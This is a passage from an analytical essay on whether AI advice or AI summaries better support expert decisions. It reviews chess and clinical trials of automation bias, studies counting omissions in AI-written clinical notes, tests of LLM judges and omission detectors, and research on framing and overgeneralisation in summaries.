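Chess is a convenient setting for testing this because computers play far better than people and can score every move. In an article about a study they first circulated in 2025, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players had no help.

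Both signals improved play. Action signals helped more with the current move, but players made more mistakes on later moves, took longer over them and struggled to regain their rhythm. Attention signals helped less at first, but players slowed down, thought harder and played better afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Weaker players got less, presumably because knowing that a position is critical is of little use to someone who can't work out what to do.

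An action signal is the more informative of the two in Blackwell's sense, because it appears at the same critical moments and also shows which move to play. A perfect reasoner could therefore never do worse with it. Human players did worse with it on the later moves, so this is a fairly clean case of extra information harming people who act on it.

There are at least two explanations. Poulidis and colleagues think that receiving the answer disrupts a player's thinking and reduces effort. If so, the remedy is to keep people thinking. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best move is best only if the player follows it up perfectly, which a person may not be able to do. An amateur who takes the advice may therefore lose from a position that a grandmaster would win. If this is the explanation, the remedy is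 to recommend moves that suit the player, and a tool that did this would still be giving advice.

Neither account gives much support to summaries. An attention signal prompts the player to look again at the board, which is in full view, whereas a summary lets the reader skip the source. Of the tools in the aspirin example, the search is closest to an attention signal, since it directs the doctor to the notes. The generative summary does some of the reader's thinking, as an action signal does.

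### Wrong advice and persuasive explanations

The clearest evidence of harm from advice comes from experiments that deliberately include wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

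These suggestions were categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They did not name a treatment, so under the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues the experiment could count as a warning about AI information just as well as about AI advice.

Large language models can have a similar effect on doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

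Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was about 28 points, assuming the other three were unaffected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial shows that wrong advice harms decisions, but it does not show that a wrong summary would harm them less, because it had no group working without AI and none that received only information.

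A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tried to help physicians spot bad advice. It gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light that summed up the assessments of three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher. The traffic light draws attention to possible errors and raises the share that users catch, without removing the recommendation. A summary could carry the same kind of warning.

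A more common way to give users something to check is to add reasons to a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong output and others in which they increased it. Adam and colleagues mention research in which making a model easier to interpret made people worse at detecting its mistakes. Explanations may have these harmful effects because they look like evidence, even when the same faulty process produced both the explanation and the advice.

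The format of the explanation also affects accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a language model's diagnosis to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, 7.2% compared with the answer alone and 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. By subtraction, the list improved accuracy by only about 2.5% compared with no AI. According to the trade report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the list also made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

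That last finding fits poorly with the assumption. A list of possibilities seems less directive than a single answer and leaves more of the choice to radiologists, yet it protected them less than an explicit argument for one diagnosis. A reader can look for a faulty step in an argument but has little to test in a list.

### How accurate advisory tools have become

The planted errors made 25% of recommendations wrong in the trauma study, 30% in the main part of the mammogram study and 50% in the two ChatGPT trials. Current tools can make fewer errors in some evaluations. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the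 time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

This lowers the advisory tool's error rate in the inequality that compares the two kinds of tool. It also brings in the mistakes people make on their own when a summary is accurate, which the inequality leaves out. On the emergency cases, a physician who accepted every answer from MAI-DxO would be wrong 20% of the time, while physicians working without it were wrong 53% of the time. A perfect summary would have to raise their accuracy from 47% to 80% to match blind acceptance of the advice. The comparison may be unfair to physicians, who in practice know their patients and can consult colleagues, but a 33-point gap leaves a lot of room to adjust for that.

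More accurate advice doesn't necessarily reduce the harm per error. If the loss in the 2025 ChatGPT trial grew in proportion to the number of wrong cases, errors in one case out of five would lower the reasoning score by about 6 points instead of 14. But people may check a more accurate tool less. Rovira and colleagues found that recommendations did more damage than information only when the aid was right most of the time.

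Doctors may also fail to benefit because they don't take good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians used either a language model or only conventional resources. Those with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that a later trial, which used a sequence of patient-care tasks, found a modest improvement from GPT-4. Because most earlier trials had used written cases, the 2026 paper tested advice given during simulated live consultations.

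People followed wrong recommendations too often in the mammogram study and made too little use of correct ones in the 2024 trial. If the tool gave a summary instead of a recommendation, people could not be misled by a wrong diagnosis, but they could not benefit from a correct one either. Whether patients would be better off depends on how often the tool is right. Tools are right more often in 2026 than they were a few years earlier, so the case for summaries is weaker.

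### Errors in the information itself

Nearly all of the recent experiments either have errors planted only in the advice or lack an information-only condition. The trauma study had accurate findings, the chess signals came from a highly accurate engine, and both ChatGPT trials altered only recommendations. These designs don't include an information tool that makes errors, so they can't be used to measure how many of its errors readers catch.

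The exceptions are the early display studies and the flags in Adam and colleagues' experiment. The faulty information in these studies was a single indicator, such as a status reading or a flag, which people could weigh against other evidence in front of them. None of the studies tested a fluent summary that leaves out one important fact and that readers use instead of the record.

Trials in working hospitals haven't filled the gap either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers checked whether doctors using the chatbot were just adopting its assessments. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts into groups, could hardly distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This suggests that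 the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But a fact missing in a few cases would barely change the average note, and a doctor who never learned it would have no reason to write it down.

One surgical resident in the trauma study raised the same concern, that an information display might "de-emphasize information that is not given". The display indeed showed which of the collected findings were normal, but not which tests the team had yet to do. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest listing the missing items alongside the findings, so that doctors can decide whether to wait for them.

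## What clinical summaries leave out, and who notices

Most experiments comparing advice with information put the errors in the advice. Medical researchers have studied errors in the information by counting what AI summaries leave out. In most of their studies, omissions outnumber hallucinations, although an omission is usually less serious than a hallucination. Physicians' own notes omit things too, and neither readers nor checking software reliably notices the omissions.

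### Why facts go missing

In the 5,000 hospital admissions used in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), the notes averaged about 580 sentences per stay, excluding templated text. A summary short enough to be useful has to drop most of that, so whoever writes it must guess well about what will matter.

Judging which clinical details are important is difficult. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading language models grade the importance of the same clinical details. The models' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written grading guide, a different pair of models reached 0.66. Doctors also disagree. In *MED-OMIT*, by Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), three doctors graded 51 facts and chose the same grade for 78% of them.

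Long inputs cause a separate problem because language models use them unevenly. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) cites research in which models recovered material from the middle of a long text least reliably. A tool that searches before it writes can lose a fact even earlier, when the ranking step discards the passage that contains it.

Some facts become important only after the tool has written the summary. Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a patient who loves iceberg lettuce. Any sensible summary would leave that out, but it could be critical if the doctor later suspects Listeria, a bacterial infection caught from food. Improving the model can't fully solve this, because the tool writes the summary before the doctor has a reason to ask about lettuce.

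*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* examined AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, and found that they most often left out patients' social and psychological circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported themselves. Doctors use normal findings to rule out diagnoses.

### Counting omissions sentence by sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report what they believe was then the largest manual check of AI-written clinical notes. They worked for Tortus AI, whose product drafts such notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes, mostly from mock GP appointments. Nearly all the experiments varied the instructions or workflow around one model, GPT-4, but in one, clinicians wrote the notes.

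Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
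| Of these, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination, although the percentages make omissions look only a little over twice as common. The omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, and the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences. The average transcript had about 110 sentences and the average note about 29. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

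A doctor reading a note cares about the chance that this note has a gap. If each of *n* sentences has the same chance *r* of going missing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one omission is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If errors occur independently, an omission rate of 3.45% per sentence gives a 98% chance of at least one omission over 110 sentences. The rate of major omissions is 0.58% (286 of 49,590 sentences), which gives a chance of about 47%. The chance of at least one major hallucination over 29 sentences is about 17%.

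The independence assumption is wrong and probably makes these figures too high. Omissions cluster, so a few bad notes can contain many of them while other notes have none. For example, in one experiment with an early version of a workflow, GPT-4 made 61 major omissions in 25 notes. In another, after the team had added writing rules and clearer instructions, it made none. Pooling the two experiments and applying the formula suggests that 71% of their notes had a major omission. Applying it to each separately gives 91% and 0%, an average of 46%.

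Those two experiments also show that instructions can matter a lot, even with the same model. The 3.45% is an average over prompts that the company tried and often abandoned, so it doesn't describe any product a doctor would use.

### Physicians leave things out too

An AI clinical summary replaces what a busy doctor would otherwise have written or read, which is rarely complete. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. Their two best configurations averaged 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note, which they present as better than human performance. But in their own experiment, clinicians left out less than the model did and hallucinated slightly more.

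The number of omissions found in clinicians' notes also depends heavily on who does the counting. Fox and colleagues audited the clinician-written notes in PriMock, the collection of mock consultations that supplied most of Asgari's transcripts. They found 574 missing facts in 53 notes, or about 11 per note, and every note had at least one discrepancy that they considered material. They counted a fact as missing if it was established in the consultation but not recorded in the note, though they acknowledge that a good note can leave some such facts out. An AI tool with six omissions per note would look worse than physicians when compared with the figure of four and better when compared with eleven, so comparisons are of little use unless the same reviewers judge both.

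*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports such a study from the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed the narrative part of discharge summaries for 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written each one. The analysis dates from July 2024, so the results are for an older model.

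| | Language model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of an average error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The errors include inaccuracies and hallucinations as well as omissions, but the comprehensiveness score suggests that the model left out more. Its average error was no more dangerous than a physician's, but it made more errors, and reviewers rated its narratives as more than twice as potentially harmful overall, though both scores were low. Even so, the reviewers had no significant preference for either author. Brevity and readability seem to make up for missing content in a reviewer's general impression, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings.

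The results were closer in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records. Reviewers rated the AI's summary above the clinicians' in 25 of 70 cases. They found 11 instances of wrong information in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians', and in one case a clinician had left out something significant.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise the notes of 100 emergency visits. Reviewers found clinically relevant omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of those by the older GPT-3.5. The study had no physician-written summaries, so these rates can't be compared with physicians' own. The hallucination rate is probably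 inflated because the model sometimes filled in text that had been blacked out for privacy, for example with the word "headache". Williams and colleagues list 15 such cases.

### Omissions in newer tools

In the 2026 studies, hallucinations have become rarer and omissions are now the main complaint. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected 147 written comments from ten physicians on chart summaries built into their record system. Most of the feedback was positive, but Lin and colleagues report that the comments flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. The hallucinations could still be serious. One summary described a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as severe.

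Some newer systems write summaries in several steps and check their own drafts. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot of one such system at Stanford, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every night it drafted an account of each patient's stay from the patient's history and latest note, revised the draft against the other notes in date order, and added citations. Eleven hospital physicians received the drafts and used them in 57% of discharges.

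The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% of the drafts as having no potential for harm. They said the omissions were mostly plans for stable long-term conditions, doubt about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. The omitted doubt worries me most, because a summary without it presents a guess as settled. The same error occurs in the aspirin example, where a possible reaction became an allergy.

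The pilot had no comparison group, and its physicians were treating the patients in the summaries. They could notice omissions because they already knew the patients' histories, which an emergency doctor who has never met the patient can't do.

Commercial scribes do less well on information that matters for prescribing. Fox and colleagues describe a companion study in which three commercial products produced 565 notes from 142 consultations. About 31% of the notes had at least one verified failure, or 25% excluding invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication, the same kind of gap that caused the harm in the contraindication example.

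### How much does one missing fact matter?

Counting omissions treats a missing allergy and a missing holiday alike. Schumacher and colleagues designed MED-OMIT to weigh each omitted fact by how much it would affect a diagnosis. The metric covers the "subjective" section of a clinical note, which sets out the patient's complaint and history. It works in five steps, all of which GPT-4 carries out in their main evaluation:

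1. It reads the conversation between doctor and patient and lists up to ten possible diagnoses, each marked probable, possible or unlikely.
2. It breaks the conversation into single facts.
3. It compares the facts with the summary and lists those that are missing. A fact counts as missing even if only part of it is, such as "severe" in "severe pain".
4. It grades each fact by how much the list of diagnoses depends on it. Leaving out a critical fact costs 1 point, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.
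5. It groups together the facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason. If a group has |*S*| facts, each gets a uniqueness score of 1/|*S*|. Pain and swelling at the same joint both point to inflammation, so each scores a half, because a doctor who reads about one can still suspect inflammation.

The penalty for an omitted fact *f* is whichever is larger, its importance *i* or its highest uniqueness score *u*. The summary's total is the sum over all omitted facts:

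Σ max(*i*_f, *u*_f)

Stephanie, a patient in the test data, is 49 and has heart failure. She has felt tired and dizzy for a couple of months, and her doctor has called her in because a blood test showed low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. GPT-4's summary describes her tiredness, dizziness and medical history accurately but omits five facts.

| Omitted fact | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin is low | 1 |
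| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She has had no shortness of breath and no trouble lying flat | 0.1 |
| She travelled to Vermont to explore the mountains | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the way | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The missing haemoglobin result accounts for more than half the total, and it is the reason for the appointment. The model left it out because it was prompted to exclude laboratory results, which belong in another section of the note. A doctor with the whole note would find the result there, but one who read only this section would miss the most useful clue to why Stephanie is tired.

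Schumacher and colleagues point out that the Vermont trip could become critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, an infection that ticks carry. If Lyme disease were on the list of diagnoses and the trip were the only fact in its group, the trip's uniqueness score would be 1/1, its penalty would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the total would be 2.7. The metric can therefore give weight to an odd detail that points to an unlikely diagnosis, but only if the model has listed that diagnosis.

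Adding up the penalties can rank several minor omissions as worse than one critical omission. In the paper's worked examples, the summary for a patient called Martha omitted five lesser facts, including her vaccination and the salty snacks she had resisted, for a total penalty of 1.7. The summary for a patient called Edward omitted one critical fact, the swelling in his ankles, for a total of 1. Schumacher and colleagues cite the pair as a sign that the weights work, since none of Martha's omissions gets the maximum penalty. But Martha's summary still gets the worse total, though most doctors would presumably rather know about Edward's swelling than about the five facts missing from Martha's summary.

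The metric also relies on GPT-4's judgement of how much the diagnosis depends on a fact, without testing this by deleting the fact and diagnosing again. Three doctors checked GPT-4's judgements and agreed with 80% of its decisions about what was missing and 89% of its importance grades. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grades already filled in and could change them. When the doctors graded a separate set of facts, they agreed with one another less often than they had agreed with GPT-4's grades.

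### Do readers notice a gap?

Psychologists have shown that people underestimate what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave experienced car mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches. These included the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and the last was "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 hypothetical cars that wouldn't start belonged under each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the branches.

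If the second group had noticed the gap, they would have moved all the cars from the missing branches to "all other problems". They moved only about half of them, and people who weren't mechanics did worse.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that mechanics who see the full diagram put 10 cars under "all other problems" and 40 under three branches that the second group never sees. The second group should put 50 under "all other problems". If it makes only half the adjustment, it puts 30 there and spreads the remaining 20 over the causes its diagram shows. Those causes then look more likely than they are, although nothing in the diagram is false.

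Later research mostly supports the result, with qualifications. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and concluded that the main one was availability, people's tendency to judge a cause more likely if it comes to mind easily. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to made the bias worse.

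A clinical summary usually has no line for "all other problems", so it gives its reader less help than the diagram did. But a doctor is not estimating frequencies from a diagram and may ask the patient about anything that seems to be missing, so the effect may differ in size for clinical summaries.

A more direct test used AI-drafted messages to patients in which researchers had planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians who reviewed the drafts caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, although missing facts might be expected to be harder to spot. This is a single study, and it tested messages rather than summaries. If the rate held for summaries, *v* in the inequality comparing the two kinds of tool would be about 0.3, and readers would act on roughly seven in ten omissions.

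### Can software notice it for them?

Having doctors check every AI note would cost too much, so companies commonly use a language model as a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges can find omissions. Their own company runs one of the judges they tested.

They built a set of notes with known errors by taking notes they had repaired to match the transcript and removing, adding or altering one fact in each. They then paired each flawed note with its correct version. The main evaluation had 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. For each pair they recorded whether the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would average 0.5.

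Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A likely reason is that the judge can look up a false statement in the transcript, while an omission leaves no text in the summary to check. Earlier work outside medicine found the same weakness in models that were given both the original and the edited document.

Even those scores overstate how well a judge would do in real use, where it must decide whether to flag a single note without a correct version to compare it with.

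| Checker | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged correct notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge, giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary judge, answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline that checks fact by fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists the facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The ordinary judges hardly distinguish incomplete notes from complete ones. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and searching automatically for a better prompt didn't give usable results. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether the note contains each one did help, because the judge no longer has to work out for itself what is missing. This pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed on ten notes, and a physician who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the pipeline every time.

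Suppose 30 notes in 100 have an omission. The single prompt would flag about 11 of them and miss 19, and would also flag four or five complete notes. That is useful as a second check but far from a guarantee that a note is complete. Neither of the improved methods worked when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, though a careful reader might find it there.

The ordinary judges were limited to short answers without step-by-step reasoning. A judge from a second family of models caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the correct ones. It was still much better at detecting added content than missing content. Judges can also mark summaries down for unimportant omissions. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, found that when a model gave summaries low completeness scores, it was mostly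 because they didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence.

Listing the facts first doesn't always help. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the facts before it wrote a note, major omissions rose to 47, from 24 with an ordinary structured prompt. The step seems more useful for checking a note than for writing one, at least with that older model.

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues introduced OmitEHR, a detector that learns what matters from doctors' past summaries rather than by asking a language model. A language model first compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the doctor's summary of each stay and marked the ones the summary reflected. A smaller model then learned to predict those marks. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes, a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers the top 100, and the detector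 shows the user any the summary misses.

OmitEHR's ranking had an AUROC of 0.828, which means that about 83% of the time it ranks a sentence reflected in the doctor's summary above one the summary left out. GPT-5-mini reached 0.806 when asked directly how likely a physician would be to include each sentence. The margin is small, and the labels for which sentences the summaries reflected came from a language model that agreed only moderately with clinicians.

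The difference was clearer in a blinded review of 25 AI-written summaries. For each summary, two clinicians examined the ten strongest candidate omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a method that relied on language models throughout. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the other method. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 from OmitEHR and 0.68 from the other method. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

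These results measure how many of the detector's warnings were right, but not how many omissions it missed, because nobody read the full records to check. OmitEHR learns from doctors' summaries, so it will also learn to overlook whatever doctors habitually leave out, which could include a patient's home circumstances.

The review suggests that earlier counts were too low. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, while the physicians in Stanford's pilot reported omissions in only a quarter of their summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text in both. Some of the difference must come from the pilot's extra drafting steps, and some from the explanations that accompanied each candidate omission in the review, which may have swayed the clinicians. But reviewers who see a list of candidates can also confirm omissions that they would not have noticed on their own.

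### What happens to the decision

The harm figures in these studies are reviewers' estimates of what an omission could lead to. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summaries and found only one that explicitly analysed risks to patient safety. That study used risk matrices, which combine estimates of how likely an error is and how bad it would be. Lin and colleagues cite older research that links missing clinical information to delayed care and a higher risk of harm, but that research predates AI summaries.

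Some evidence suggests that short summaries keep enough information for a particular decision. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to identify patients with heart failure from hospital admission notes, and from summaries of those notes at three lengths. The full notes averaged 412 words and gave an average AUROC of 0.939. Summaries of 262 words gave 0.927, and summaries of 87 words, nearly four-fifths shorter than the full notes, gave 0.900.

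That is a point in favour of summaries, with two limits. First, the reader was a model trained on thousands of summaries in the same format, so it could learn what an omission meant, which a doctor reading one summary can't. Second, the test covered a single question about a common condition. The notes included medical history and current medication, which often give strong hints of heart failure. A detail like Stephanie's trip to Vermont, which matters for one rare question, would be harder to keep.

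Errors can also pass from one summary to the next. Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries into real hospital records and had other models write an account of the stay. The accounts were slightly but consistently worse than when the inserted text was copied from earlier notes by people. In another test, they added an unconfirmed diagnosis to a note, worded as a possibility. It reappeared in the main model's account in about 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's condition and 16% when it wasn't. Seven of the carried-over diagnoses were truly unsupported, and a clinician judged that five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These errors were additions, but a later tool that reads only the summary would repeat its omissions just as easily.

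No published study appears to have given some clinicians a summary with an important fact and others the same summary without it, then compared what they decided and whether they opened the record. Such a trial would also need a group given only the record, because a doctor who skims several hundred pages in ten minutes may also miss the fact the summary omits. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites estimates that outpatient clinicians already spend close to 80 minutes a day reviewing charts.

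## How the wording and order of a summary change what readers choose

The summaries in the contraindication example did harm by leaving out a fact. A summary that includes every important fact and says nothing false can still steer its reader, because people respond to the wording and order of facts. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Researchers have good evidence that AI summaries often differ in tone from their sources, and that one-sided summaries shift opinions. They have much less evidence about how such summaries affect doctors, lawyers and analysts at work.

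### The same odds as survival or as death

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. At the time, radiation offered better short-term odds of survival and surgery better long-term odds. Some participants read the outcomes as probabilities of living and others as probabilities of dying.

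All three groups found surgery much more attractive when they read survival rates rather than death rates. According to *Puzzle*, an exercise on the website Statistics.com, 84% of the doctors chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survived the first month, and 50% did when they read that 10% died in that month. The wording therefore determined the choice for at least a third of the doctors.

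The two statements are logically equivalent, so neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense, and a perfect reasoner would choose the same treatment after reading either.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when participants knew which treatment was which, and when they read life expectancies instead of cumulative probabilities (the chances of being alive at various times). These versions differ in content, but a tool that condenses a trial report into two sentences has to decide whether to name the treatments and which statistic to give, and this experiment suggests that these choices can favour one treatment.

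Positive wording may not always have the same effect. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) examined a reversal of the classic pattern in choices between medical treatments and looked for its cause in how the decision problem was formulated. A designer correcting for framing can't assume that survival figures always make the riskier treatment look better.

### Three ways to slant a summary without a false sentence

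The patient in the aspirin example had a rash in 2021 that may have been a reaction to aspirin, and has since taken aspirin for headaches without trouble. A summary could slant these facts in at least three ways.

- **Tone.** "An isolated rash in 2021, with no trouble since" and "a possible allergic reaction, though later doses caused no reported trouble" describe the same notes, but the second sounds more worrying.
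- **Order.** A summary can open with the rash or with the headaches, and a hurried doctor may remember mainly the opening.
- **Overgeneralisation.** "The patient tolerates aspirin" goes further than the record, which shows only that some doses for headaches caused no trouble.

An overgeneralised sentence may be true, but it counts as a hallucination under the broad definition because the source doesn't support it. It is also harder to spot than most hallucinations because the source contains a very similar statement.

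### Research summaries that claim too much

Language models often overgeneralise when they summarise scientific papers. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

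Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with summaries by people, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is true of the odds but usually not of the probability. If people overgeneralised in 10% of summaries, the models would do so in about 35%, and if people did so in 30%, the models would in about 67%.

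A broad claim is closer to advice than a narrow one. A doctor who reads that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial of men under 60 still has to ask whether the result applies to a woman of 80, but one who reads that the drug lowers blood pressure has less reason to ask. The broader summary doesn't recommend the drug, but it implies that the result applies to her, which a careful reader would otherwise have judged before prescribing it.

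The study scored texts, so it doesn't show how often overgeneralised summaries change a prescription. The newest models it names, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, and later models may well do better. The finding that asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem still matters, because many users would try that first.

### Scoring tone and order

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tried to measure the other two kinds of slant. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method, in which models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

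To score tone, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

*φ* = (1/*n*) Σ 𝟙(*f*_source ≠ *f*_summary)

Here *n* is the number of summaries, *f* is the label, and 𝟙 is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

They scored order by cutting each source into three equal parts and calculating the cosine similarity between the summary and each part. A summary counted as favouring the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. The score did not use the final third.

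Alessa and colleagues found that, on average across six models and both kinds of text, the summary's tone differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases and the summary favoured the beginning of the source in 10.12%. The rates varied a lot between models.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Favoured the beginning, reviews | Favoured the beginning, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
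| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

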